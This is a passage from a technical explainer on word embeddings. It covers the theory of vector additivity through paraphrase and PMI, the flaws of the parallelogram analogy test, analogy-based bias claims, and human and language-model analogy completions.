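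Later work calls the relation between "koruna" and the set {Czech, currency} a paraphrase, in a technical sense. "King" paraphrases the set {man, royal} if the stretches of text that contain both "man" and "royal" have nearly the same distribution of other words as those that contain "king". The order and grammar of the words in the set don't matter. The definition also doesn't depend on whether a reader would take the same meaning from both, which is how we judge a paraphrase in everyday use.

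### Common words counted twice

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram – Zipf + Uniform = Vector Additivity*, introduced a probabilistic definition of paraphrase and derived additivity from it. For a set of words $\mathcal W=\{w_1,\dots,w_m\}$, they define the paraphrase as the word whose induced distribution has the smallest KL divergence from that of the set. They use the original softmax skip-gram model, in which $p(c\mid w)$ is proportional to $\exp(w\cdot c)$. That model also treats the words in a window as independent of one another once the middle word is known. Bayes' rule then gives

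$$p(c\mid\mathcal W)\;\propto\;p(c)^{1-m}\prod_i p(c\mid w_i)\;\propto\;p(c)^{1-m}\exp\big((w_1+\dots+w_m)\cdot c\big)$$

The exponential is the model's prediction for a single word whose vector is the sum. The factor in front of it depends on how common the context word is. If all words are equally common, this factor is the same for every $c$, so it drops out and the sum is exactly the paraphrase's vector.

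Real word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common word is about 10,000 times as frequent as the word ranked 10,000th. For a set of two words, the factor missing from the sum is $1/p(c)$, so the sum overweights the most common word by a factor of about 10,000 relative to the word ranked 10,000th. The vectors of "man" and "royal" each encode that "the" is likely to appear nearby, so adding them counts the frequency of "the" twice.

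When words are not equally frequent, Gittens and colleagues get a different rule, and finding the paraphrase means solving a system of nonlinear equations. They concede that equal frequencies are unrealistic, but note that additivity improves when word2vec randomly discards occurrences of common words before training. It keeps each occurrence of a word of frequency $f$ with probability $\sqrt{t/f}$, where $t$ is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of the text is cut to about 0.07% of the text's original length. Discarding therefore brings the frequencies closer together but doesn't make them equal.

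Negative sampling gets rid of the frequency problem more thoroughly, because it divides by the frequency of the context word. Rewriting the formula above in terms of PMI gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid\mathcal W)}{p(c)}=\sum_i\mathrm{PMI}(w_i,c)-\text{constant}$$

whatever the word frequencies are. But this still relies on the independence assumption, which Allen considers a strong one. Allen also objects to the definition. Every set has some word with the smallest divergence, even {trombone, mortgage}, but the smallest divergence may still be large, in which case the word has little to do with the set.

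### An identity with error terms

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, keep the idea of matching distributions but require the match to hold for each context word separately. They define the paraphrase error of a word $w_*$ and a set $\mathcal W$ as

$$\rho(c)=\log\frac{p(c\mid w_*)}{p(c\mid\mathcal W)}$$

and say that $w_*$ paraphrases $\mathcal W$ if $\rho(c)$ is small for every $c$. The set has to be small enough for all its words to fit comfortably in one window. The word and the set needn't be equally frequent.

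Their central result, Lemma 1, compares the PMI of $w_*$ with the summed PMI of the set. For one context word, the definition of PMI gives

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_*,c)-\sum_i\mathrm{PMI}(w_i,c)=\log\frac{p(w_*\mid c)}{\prod_i p(w_i\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(w_*)}{\prod_i p(w_i)}$$

These ratios compare one word with a product over several, and have no obvious meaning. To give them one, bring in $p(\mathcal W)$, the probability that all the words of the set occur together, and $p(\mathcal W\mid c)$, the same probability when $c$ is present. Multiplying and dividing the first ratio by $p(\mathcal W\mid c)$ and the second by $p(\mathcal W)$ turns the right-hand side into

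$$\log\frac{p(w_*\mid c)}{p(\mathcal W\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(w_*)}{p(\mathcal W)}+\log\frac{p(\mathcal W\mid c)}{\prod_i p(w_i\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(\mathcal W)}{\prod_i p(w_i)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the first two terms together equal $\rho(c)$. Calling the third term $\sigma(c)$ and the fraction's logarithm in the last one $\tau$, we get

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w_*,c)=\sum_i\mathrm{PMI}(w_i,c)+\rho(c)+\sigma(c)-\tau$$

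$\tau$ measures how much more often the words of the set occur together than they would if they were independent. For a set of two words, it is their PMI. $\sigma(c)$ is the same measure restricted to text where $c$ is present, so it has one value for each context word. For {hot, dog}, $\tau$ is large, and $\sigma(c)$ is probably larger when $c$ is "mustard" and smaller when $c$ is "kennel". The difference $\sigma(c)-\tau$ is the dependence error, which does not depend on $w_*$.

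The lemma is an identity, so it holds for any word and any set. "Banana" satisfies it with {man, royal}, but with a very large paraphrase error. The lemma is useful because it implies that a sum should work when the paraphrase error and the dependence error are both small. Allen and Hospedales state that the dependence error vanishes only if the words are independent both overall and given each context word, but a weaker condition is enough. The two terms cancel whenever $\sigma(c)=\tau$ for every $c$, that is, when no context word changes how strongly the words of the set are associated with one another.

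With idioms, one of the two errors can be large while the other is small. Mikolov and colleagues give "Boston Globe", a newspaper, as a phrase whose meaning isn't a natural combination of its parts. Text that contains both "Boston" and "Globe" is mostly about the newspaper, so a single token for the newspaper should paraphrase the set quite well. But the tendency of the two words to occur together probably varies a great deal with the context, and if so, the sum of their vectors is wrong even though the paraphrase holds. Mikolov and colleagues avoided the problem by detecting such phrases automatically and giving each its own vector.

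Linear projection carries the identity from PMI vectors to word vectors. With the context matrix $C$ held fixed, the least-squares word vector is $L$ times the PMI vector, where $L=(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$. Applying $L$ to every term gives

$$w_*=\sum_i w_i+L\,(\rho+\sigma-\tau\mathbf 1)$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. This requires the columns of $C$ to be linearly independent, which is a mild condition when there are far fewer dimensions than words. For word2vec, whose compression is not linear, Allen and Hospedales assume that sums survive approximately and don't prove it. Word2vec also has the shift by $\log k$. A sum of $m$ vectors contains $m$ shifts and a single word's vector only one, which leaves an extra error of $(m-1)\log k$. For two words and five random draws this is 1.61 in every entry, as much as a fivefold change in how often words co-occur.

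### The surface that PMI vectors lie on

The dependence error also has a geometric meaning, because not every list of numbers can be a PMI vector. Allen and colleagues derive the set of possible PMI vectors from the set of possible induced distributions. An induced distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, and these lists form a flat shape (a line segment for two context words, a triangle for three). Dividing each entry by $p(c)$ stretches this shape, and taking logarithms bends it into a curved surface. With two equally common context words, the result is the curve $e^x+e^y=2$.

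In general, a list $s$ lies on the surface only if

$$\sum_c p(c)\,e^{s(c)}=1$$

since $p(c)\,e^{s(c)}$ is the probability that $s$ implies for context word $c$. The origin passes this test and represents a word whose presence tells us nothing about its neighbours. A list of all positive numbers fails it, because no word can make every context word more likely at once.

For the sum of two PMI vectors, the test becomes

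$$\sum_c p(c)\,r_1(c)\,r_2(c)=1$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the co-occurrence ratios of the two words. Each word's ratios average to 1 when weighted by $p(c)$. The condition therefore holds exactly when the two sets of ratios are uncorrelated across context words. Words that favour the same contexts give a total above 1, and words that favour opposite contexts give a total below it. Exact zero correlation is a demanding condition, so most sums miss the surface.

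The four-word language of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" can show both outcomes. Add two target words, rare enough to leave the frequencies of the original four unchanged. "Royal" is neutral about gender and has ratios of 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 with the four context words. "Male" is neutral about rank and has ratios of 1.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.8. Their PMI vectors are:

| PMI vector of | king | queen | man | woman |
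|---|---|---|---|---|
| royal | 0.405 | 0.405 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| male | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.182 | −0.223 |
| sum of the two | 0.588 | 0.182 | −0.511 | −0.916 |

The sum is exactly the PMI vector of "king". In terms of ratios, 1.5 times 1.2 is 1.8, and so on along the row.

This example requires "male" to be neutral about rank. In this language "man" goes with ordinary words and avoids royal ones, so "man" plus "royal" gives ratios of 0.9, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. These imply probabilities that add up to only 0.75, and the sum is the PMI vector of "male" lowered by 0.288 in every entry. Adding "royal" cancels the association between "man" and ordinary words, leaving only gender. The textbook example "man" plus "royal" equals "king" therefore works best if "man" carries little information about rank, which is at least more plausible in English than in this four-word language.

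Adding "king" to itself squares its ratios. Multiplying these by 0.25 gives implied probabilities of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 1.3, so no word can have this PMI vector. The same would happen with "king" and a perfect synonym, such as "monarch" in a language where all monarchs are kings. In the everyday sense "king" is an excellent paraphrase of "king and monarch", but the sum counts the shared evidence twice. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 doesn't fix this, since the first would become 0.62, while its real value for "king" is 0.45. A search by cosine would not reveal the failure, because doubling a vector leaves its direction unchanged.

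Allen and colleagues use the surface to separate the two kinds of error. The dependence error is the step from the sum back to the surface, where the PMI vector of the set lies. The paraphrase error is the remaining step along the surface to the word in question. Only the paraphrase error reflects how the set relates in meaning to the word, and the dependence error can obscure it.

### Close sums that aren't paraphrases

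If a word paraphrases a set of words and the dependence error is small, the sum of the set's vectors is close to the word's vector. The converse is false, as Allen and Hospedales point out, because the errors may be large but cancel. They consider this very unlikely for full PMI vectors, since the errors would have to cancel for thousands of context words at once. Compression is the more serious risk. A projection from 10,000 dimensions to 300 sends every vector in a 9,700-dimensional subspace to zero, so any error in that subspace doesn't show up in the compressed vectors.

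Compressing the four-word language to one dimension keeps only its strongest pattern, which separates royal context words from ordinary ones. "Royal", "king" and "queen" all get the same coordinate. "Male" gets zero, and so does "female", whose ratios are 0.8, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2. "Royal" plus "female" now equals "king" exactly, although in the full space the same sum is the PMI vector of "queen".

Cosine similarity can also fail to distinguish AND from OR. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, point out that sums correspond to AND and ask what operation corresponds to OR. A word that means OR, such as "child" for "boy or girl", has an induced distribution that mixes those of the two words. When PMI values are small, its vector is approximately the average of theirs, weighted by frequency. If the two words are equally frequent, this average is half their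 sum, so it points in the same direction as the sum and has a cosine similarity of 1 with it.

In the four-word language, each ratio for "royal" is exactly the average of the ratios for "king" and "queen", so "royal" means "king or queen". The sum of the vectors for "king" and "queen" has a cosine above 0.999 with the vector for "royal". But if "king" and "queen" are independent given each context word, "man" is 2.5 times as likely near "royal" as near "king" and "queen" together, which makes "royal" a poor paraphrase of the set {king, queen}. The near-perfect cosine then comes from a different relation.

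### How the four relations fit together

Allen and colleagues arrange relatedness, similarity, paraphrase and analogy in a hierarchy. At the base is relatedness, a single PMI value for two words. The other three relations all compare whole PMI vectors or the distributions behind them:

| Relation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Relatedness | one word with one context word |
| Similarity | one word with one word, across all context words |
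| Paraphrase | one word with a set of words, across all context words |
| Analogy | one set of words with another, across all context words |

Similarity is then the special case of paraphrase in which the set contains one word. In that case, $\rho$ is the offset between two PMI vectors, and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both zero. The formal definitions don't match exactly, because KL divergence gives little weight to rare context words, while the definition of paraphrase requires a small error for every context word.

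This suggests that sums should be less reliable than nearest neighbours, since dependence error arises once a set has two words. Paraphrase is also harder to check than similarity, because $p(c\mid\mathcal W)$ for a set of two words requires counts of triples rather than pairs. Few stretches of text contain both "man" and "royal", and far fewer also contain any particular third word. Allen and Hospedales assume a corpus large enough for all these probabilities to be above zero.

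### Tests on phrases and compounds

Studying frequent phrases is one way around the shortage of data. Paperno and Baroni (2016), in *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*, took 2.8 billion words of English and collected adjective–noun phrases that occurred at least 1,000 times. They computed each phrase's PMI with each of 872 common nouns in the same sentence, and compared it with the sum of the adjective's and the noun's PMIs with the same context noun. The paraphrase error is zero by construction because the phrase serves as both the word and the set. The remaining error is the dependence error, which here is the change in the attraction between adjective and noun when the context word is present.

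The sums overestimated the phrases' PMI. Over about 4,700 test phrases, the average PMI was 0.55 for the adjective and 0.63 for the noun, which predicts 1.18 for the phrase, but the observed average was 0.80. More than 92% of the phrases had an average PMI below the additive prediction. The main analysis covered only context nouns with which the phrase had a positive PMI, which should if anything favour high values for phrases. The pattern remained when negative values were included.

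Paperno and Baroni suggest two reasons. First, the adjective and the noun may share a topic with the context word. "Logical" and "operator" both go with "calculus", so adding their PMI values counts that association twice, as with "king" plus "king". Second, the words may disambiguate each other. "Operator" can occur near "automobile" when it means a person who runs a machine, and "logical" can occur there in its ordinary sense, but "logical operator" hardly ever does.

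They then tried to reduce the sum's mean squared error, which was 0.75 with raw PMI vectors. Subtracting a fixed correction for each context word reduced it to 0.66, and giving the adjective and the noun a weight each, fitted on other phrases, reduced it to 0.39. Even multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, which has no theoretical justification, did better than adding them, with an error of 0.61. If the overcounting grows with the size of the PMI values being added, a fixed correction can't adapt to it, which would explain why the weights worked better.

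*The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) represents a phrase by half the sum of its word vectors, and separates each word's occurrences inside the phrase from those outside it. The separation suggests another reason for weights below one. If two words occurred only together, each would have nearly the same neighbours as the phrase, so half the sum of their vectors would be about right and the full sum would be about twice as long as it should be.

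These results concern long vectors of co-occurrence statistics. For trained word vectors, Naito and colleagues argue that the constants word2vec and GloVe add to PMI significantly distort sums. They subtract the frequency-weighted average of the target vectors from each target vector, and do the same for the context vectors. This cancels any term that depends only on the target word or only on the context word, including the shift by $\log k$. The dot products then equal PMI up to three KL divergences, which are negligible when PMI values are small. On text8, the centred vectors reproduced PMI more accurately, and subtracting the unweighted average instead gave substantially different results.

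Centring also improved composition. Naito and colleagues report that it raised the share of correct answers among the top 100 candidates by a factor of 3.5, so the uncentred vectors must have put the right answer there less than 30% of the time. The list headed by "koruna" and "Hanoi" is therefore a poor guide to how often a sum of raw word vectors finds the right word. Centring helped much less on a 2012 test of sentence similarity, where they represented each sentence by the sum of its word vectors. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.55 for word2vec and from 0.32 to 0.37 for GloVe. A long sum may get the general topic right despite large errors, but finding one word in a whole vocabulary takes far more precision.

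## Analogy as a shared offset: what the tests show

An analogy compares one pair of words with another, as in "man is to woman as king is to queen". If the four words are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the parallelogram model claims that both pairs have the same offset:

$$b-a=d-c$$

The four vectors are then the corners of a parallelogram, and anyone who knows three of them can find the fourth as $b-a+c$.

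The four-word language contains exact parallelograms, though real text may be less regular. "Woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king" are both (−0.405, 0.405, −0.405, 0.405), because changing a word's gender multiplies or divides each co-occurrence ratio by 1.5, whatever the word's rank.

The parallelogram model is much older than word2vec. *Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) traces it to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed it in 1973. They placed the names of animals in a space of a few dimensions so that distances matched dissimilarities, and found that parallelograms worked well for analogies in that small set. In 1993 Sadler and Shoben found that a simpler rule, which looks for a near neighbour of one of the given words, fitted people's choices better for analogies about occupations. The model attracted little attention until 2013, when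 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig applied it to vectors from a neural network trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. The largest vectors gave the right word for 39.6% of their grammatical questions, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing.

### The standard test

To complete "$a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to what?", a program computes $b-a+c$ and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result:

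$$\hat d=\underset{x\,\notin\,\{a,b,c\}}{\arg\max}\;\cos(x,\;b-a+c)$$

Much of the dispute about the test concerns the condition under the arg max, which bars the three query words from being answers.

The usual benchmark is a set of 19,544 questions that Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013. It covers 14 relations, some about the world ("Athens" and "Greece") and some grammatical ("amazing" and "amazingly"). The set combines each pair of words with every other pair from the same relation, so 23 pairs of masculine and feminine words yield 506 questions. The questions are spread very unevenly across the relations, and 7,497 of them, or 38%, ask for the country or state of a city, according to the counts in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016). *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017)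 reports scores from roughly 40% to 75% on the whole set.

### Three sources of a right answer

For vectors of length 1, the test ranks candidates by $x\cdot b-x\cdot a+x\cdot c$. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, point out that this means looking for a word similar to $b$ and $c$ but not to $a$. One large similarity can decide the answer. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", their word2vec vectors gave "Mosul", a large Iraqi city. "Iraq" is slightly closer to "England" than "Mosul" is, but "Mosul" has a cosine of 0.755 with "Baghdad", while "Iraq" has only 0.631.

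Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separate the ingredients of the score. Writing $o$ for the offset $b-a$, the dot product of the computed point with the right answer $d$ is

$$(c+o)\cdot d \;=\; c\cdot d \;+\; o\cdot(d-c) \;+\; o\cdot c$$

The term $c\cdot d$ measures how close the two words in the second pair are, and they may be close whatever the relation between them. In the four-word language, the nearest neighbour of "king" is already "queen", so a program could get that analogy right without using "man" or "woman". The term $o\cdot(d-c)$ measures how well the two offsets align, which is the property the parallelogram model describes. The last term is the same for every candidate.

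Offsets can align even when the vectors don't encode the relation. Countries tend to occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so an offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction. "Paris" minus "China" therefore aligns with "Beijing" minus "France", although both pairs are wrong. A correct answer may reflect truly parallel offsets, closeness between the words in a pair, or this grouping of words by category.

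Closeness is the largest of the three terms in the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues analysed. Levy and Goldberg had earlier shown its importance by scoring candidates only by the direction of their offset from $c$, which cut accuracy on the Google set from 62.7% to 14.5%. Following the direction of "woman" minus "man" from "king" leads to many feminine words that aren't royal. But on a different benchmark, which supplies a short list of related pairs to rank, direction alone reached 44.8%, against 38.5% for the standard score. Direction carries information about relations, but far too little to find one word in a whole vocabulary.

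Levy and Goldberg also tested uncompressed vectors of PMI values, with negative values set to zero. When they multiplied similarities instead of adding them, so that no single term could dominate, these vectors scored 68.2% on the Google set and word2vec scored 66.7%. The regularities are therefore already in the co-occurrence statistics, and compression mostly preserves them.

### When the query words are allowed

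Linzen ran the test with the query words allowed as answers, using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large web corpus. The nearest word to $b-a+c$ was $c$ itself in 93% of cases and $b$ in another 5%. So "man is to woman as king is to what?" would usually get the answer "king".

Rogers and colleagues suggest that the offset is usually too small to move $c$ to a different word. Fournier and colleagues find instead that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves, and that the trouble is their direction. For vectors of length 1, the right answer $d$ beats $c$ only if

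$$o\cdot(d-c)\;>\;1-c\cdot d$$

The right-hand side is half the squared length of $d-c$. If the two offsets are equally long, the condition is equivalent to the cosine between them being above 0.5, or the angle being below 60 degrees. In these word2vec vectors, the average cosine is about 0.3 even for the most regular relations. Adding the offset therefore moves the point a long way, but mostly in a direction where there are no words, so $c$ remains the nearest word.

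Excluding the query words as answers makes the test workable, but it also lets a method get answers right just by picking a nearby word. Linzen measured this effect by comparing the standard method with two baselines that ignore part of the question. In vectors trained with a window of five words on each side, the standard method averaged 60% accuracy across relations. Ignoring $a$ and looking for a word close to both $b$ and $c$ averaged 31%, and taking the nearest neighbour of $c$ averaged 24%. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time.

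The offset still improves accuracy in those averages, but more accurate models don't always gain more from it. With a window of two words, the standard method averaged 53%, which was 42 points above the nearest-neighbour baseline. With a window of ten, it averaged 58% but was only 33 points above the baseline. The more accurate of the two models therefore shows less evidence of consistent offsets.

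### Analogies as evidence of bias

The exclusion rule can do more harm when the natural answer is one of the query words. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) helped make analogies a popular way to show that word vectors absorb stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated such queries on Google's word2vec vectors with and without the rule:

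| Query | Query words barred | Query words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual rule stops the program from returning a query word, so its failure to return "doctor" is no evidence of bias. The "doctor" in the right-hand column doesn't show fairness either, because the program often repeats a query word when the rule is removed. A typical result is "man is to king as woman is to king". Accuracy on the Google set drops from 74% to 21% without the rule, mostly because of these repeats. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors encode human biases but argue that analogies are the wrong way to measure them.

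Other choices also affect the result. The 2016 work had a second formula, which looks for word pairs with a similar direction and limits the distance between the words in each pair. With the vocabulary restricted to the 50,000 most frequent words, as in that work, the formula completes man, doctor and woman with "midwife". With 10,000 words the answer is "nurse", and with 100,000 it is "gynecologist", which ranks 51,839th by frequency and was therefore just outside the original vocabulary. A tighter distance limit with the smallest vocabulary gives "doctors". Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues used five sets of vectors to try to reproduce a published list of six biased analogies. On average, three of the reported answers ranked in the top 20, but one, "warzone", ranked 7,172nd.

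### Which relations work

In 2016, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka built a harder benchmark, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, for a total of 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflectional, such as "student" and "students", and ten are derivational, such as "bake" and "baker". Ten are encyclopedic, such as a country and its language, and ten are lexicographic, such as synonyms, opposites, and kinds of thing.

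GloVe, which had reached 75% on the Google set, averaged 28.5% on BATS, according to opening remarks at the workshop RepEval (2019). Rogers and colleagues found that its accuracy was about 59% on inflectional relations, 26% on encyclopedic ones and 8% on derivational ones. Accuracy fell as the vectors for the words in a question got further apart. "Man" and "woman" are close because they occur with many of the same verbs, whereas "govern" and "government" are different parts of speech and occur with different words. Accuracy also dropped at the very highest similarities, because of the exclusion rule. If snow is to white as sugar is to white, the program can't give the right answer because "white" is already in the question. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes neural models later than word2vec and GloVe that also do worse on purely semantic analogies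 than on sets that include grammatical ones.

Some relations can't have an exactly shared offset. If Chicago and Springfield both had the same offset to Illinois, they would have the same vector. The same is true of any relation that maps many words to one, such as "turtle" and "lizard" to "reptile". In a symmetric relation such as synonymy, if "couch" minus "sofa" is the shared offset, then "sofa" minus "couch" must be too, which is possible only if the offset is zero. A score well above zero on either kind of relation must therefore come from approximate offsets or from closeness.

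Linzen's reversed questions fit this reasoning. The standard method was right 69% of the time going from a US city to its state, but 17% of the time going from the state to the city. Reversing an analogy only reverses the offset, so a pure test of parallelism would give the same result both ways. But many-to-one relations can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%. Across relations, the change in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the change in the nearest-neighbour baseline, so much of the change seems to depend on how crowded the space is around each kind of word.

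Low accuracy doesn't prove that the vectors lack the relation. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a method that learned from several example pairs recovered some relations that a single offset missed.

### Measuring parallelism directly

Critics had shown that the test was flawed, but not whether the offsets are parallel. Fournier and colleagues measured this without searching for an answer word. For each BATS relation, they took the cosine between every two offsets and averaged the results. They then shuffled the pairs within the relation, so that "France" might be paired with "Beijing" and "China" with "Paris", and repeated the measurement. Shuffling keeps the same kinds of words but breaks the correct pairs.

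Their main measure, the pairing consistency score, compares the two sets of cosines. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between true offsets exceeds a randomly chosen one between shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every true cosine is higher. For Google's word2vec vectors, the results are:

| Relation type | Standard accuracy | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
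|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | .686 | .295 | .111 | .851 |
| Derivational | .158 | .156 | .088 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic | .198 | .198 | .170 | .559 |
| Lexicographic | .063 | .031 | .015 | .539 |

A cosine of 0.295 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so the offsets are far from parallel, unlike the arrows in the usual illustrations. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes offsets as generally closer to perpendicular than to parallel. But unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, and offsets between randomly chosen words had a mean cosine of zero. Inflectional offsets are therefore considerably more aligned than offsets between random words.

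For encyclopedic relations, however, shuffled offsets are nearly as parallel as the true ones (0.170 against 0.198). Pairs built from mismatched encyclopedic categories, which share no relation, scored higher than both, at 0.260. Most of the apparent regularity in relations such as capitals and languages therefore comes from the grouping of words into fields, though the consistency score of 0.559 allows for a small effect of the actual pairing.

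The standard test also misranks relations and models. It puts encyclopedic relations ahead of derivational ones, whereas pairing consistency reverses the order. On inflectional relations, Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that adds knowledge from a database of facts, scored only 36% on the standard test, about half of word2vec's score, but had the highest pairing consistency of six models, at 0.924.

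Averaging helps bring out a weak common direction. For 50 pairs whose offsets have a mean cosine of 0.295 with each other, a formula in the same study implies an average cosine of about 0.56 with their mean direction. Some of that is automatic, since 50 unrelated offsets would reach 0.14. A direction found by averaging many examples can therefore look much more consistent than the individual offsets are with each other. Any theory of why offsets are parallel has to explain a weak tendency that varies by relation, not the accuracy figures of the standard test.

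### How people complete analogies

Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed the parallelogram as a model of human reasoning, so Peterson and colleagues compared it with how people complete analogies. They collected about 30 completions for each of more than 800 unfinished analogies, such as "wrench is to toolbox as goldfish is to what?" They then ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to $b-a+c$ and, separately, by closeness to $c$ alone.

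The simpler rule, closeness to $c$, fitted people's answers better even though it uses only half of the question. Where the two rules ranked an answer differently, closeness to $c$ gave the better rank for 54% of answers with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. This narrow lead comes from the less common answers. For people's most frequent answers, the parallelogram did slightly better, though not significantly. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that people who felt rushed or confused may also have fallen back on a word close to $c$.

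To avoid that problem, they asked other people to rate how similar the relations in two complete word pairs were, and correlated the ratings with the cosine between the pairs' offsets. The ratings and cosines matched best for relations between an agent or action and its object, such as "farmer" and "tractor". They did not match at all for similar words, opposites, and things paired with a quality they lack, such as "harmony" and "discordant". The argument about symmetric relations would predict the failure on similar words and opposites.

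Two further experiments extend Tversky's criticism of similarity to relations between pairs of words. People's judgments broke two rules that distances between offsets must obey, whatever word vectors are used. The first rule is symmetry. People rated the similarity of "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" at 4.76 out of 7 when they saw the pairs in that order, but at only 2.36 when they saw the second pair first. Order made a significant difference in 75 of 500 such comparisons, where chance would produce about 25. The second rule is the triangle inequality, which nine of the twelve triples tested violated. For example, "nurse : patient" resembles "mother : baby", which resembles "frog : tadpole", but "nurse : patient" does not resemble "frog : tadpole".

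The likely reason is that a pair of words can have several relations. A mother cares for a baby and is also its parent, and people pick whichever relation suits the comparison. A fixed offset has to represent all of these relations at once. Peterson and colleagues note that the objection might not apply to vectors that change with context.

### Language models' answers

Poor completions may reflect the limits of the people producing them rather than a flaw in the parallelogram model. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave 846 of the same unfinished analogies to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per analogy from each model. They then recruited 390 people to rate human and model completions on a 7-point scale, and excluded the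 13% who failed attention checks. The ratings covered only the analogies from one of the three original sets.

Five of the six models scored significantly higher than people, but the differences were small, at most 0.18 points (for GPT-5-mini). The sixth model, Qwen3-32B, scored about the same as people. The models' answers also lay closer to the parallelogram's prediction in GloVe space than people's did. The top 0.1% of the ranking, which is still about 2,200 words, contained 86% of the models' answers and 78% of people's. On this measure, closeness to $c$ again predicted both models' and people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

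People also rated how good the completions were. Where a model's answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's, they tended to get higher ratings. Completions that were closer to $c$ or used more common words tended to get slightly lower ratings. These ratings are the best evidence that the parallelogram describes what makes an analogy good, as distinct from which completions people produce. But across completions, closeness to $b-a+c$ in GloVe had a correlation of only 0.16 with the ratings, which accounts for less than 3% of their variation.

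The models' advantage came from giving fewer bad answers. Their most frequent answer made up 85% of their responses, against 64% for people, whose less common answers were often poor. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model was significantly better than people, and two were rated lower. Part of the difference comes from how the four open models were set up. They sampled only from the most likely words, which together made up 90% of the probability, and this cuts off the kind of unusual answers that lowered people's average. Even among the most frequent answers, those that fit the parallelogram better tended to be rated higher.

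Liu and colleagues also adjusted GloVe's vectors to fit 123,454 other analogies more closely. The parallelogram's first guess then matched 9.8% of people's answers, up from 4.8%, and its correlation with ratings rose to 0.24. They see this as strong support for the parallelogram model. The result shows that vectors forming more exact parallelograms predict people's judgments better, but the extra structure came from training on analogies, so it doesn't show that text alone would produce it.

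These comparisons used GloVe vectors for every answer, so they don't measure offsets inside the language models. Liu and colleagues tested the four open models' own vectors separately. In GloVe, a rise of one standard deviation in the alignment between offsets went with a rise of 0.193 standard deviations in rating (the standardised coefficient). The coefficients for the models' own vectors of isolated words ranged from 0.033 to 0.094, and vectors computed from the full text of the analogy predicted ratings even less well. The models can evidently produce answers that fit a parallelogram in GloVe without having clear parallelograms in their own vectors, at least in the ones Liu and colleagues tested.

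## Does paraphrase explain the offsets?

At word2vec's optimum, "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" exactly when two probability ratios agree for every context word $c$:

$$\frac{p(c\mid\text{king})}{p(c\mid\text{man})}=\frac{p(c\mid\text{queen})}{p(c\mid\text{woman})}$$

Pennington and colleagues suggested this condition in 2014, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves it for vectors that fit PMI without error. The logarithm of each ratio is the dot product of an offset with the vector of $c$. If the context vectors span the space, two offsets that have the same dot product with every context vector must be equal.

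But this doesn't explain why real text should have nearly equal ratios, or why the pattern should survive compression, which introduces large errors into individual dot products. The main theories differ in which of these gaps they address.

### Word vectors spread evenly in all directions

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) deals mainly with compression. It models a text's topic as a point $t$ that wanders slowly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. At each step the model generates one word, and the probability of word $w$ is proportional to $\exp(v_w\cdot t)$, where $v_w$ is the word's vector. The key assumption is that the word vectors are isotropic, meaning they have no preferred direction.

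Isotropy makes the probabilities easy to calculate. The sum that turns scores into probabilities has nearly the same value, $Z$, wherever the topic is. Neighbouring words share almost the same topic, so the probability of seeing $w$ and $w'$ together is the average of $\exp((v_w+v_{w'})\cdot t)/Z^2$ over the sphere. For a random point $t$, the dot product in the exponent roughly follows a normal distribution with variance $\lVert v_w+v_{w'}\rVert^2/d$, and the exponential of such a variable averages to the exponential of half its variance. This gives

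$$\log p(w,w')\approx\frac{\lVert v_w+v_{w'}\rVert^2}{2d}-2\log Z\qquad\qquad \log p(w)\approx\frac{\lVert v_w\rVert^2}{2d}-\log Z$$

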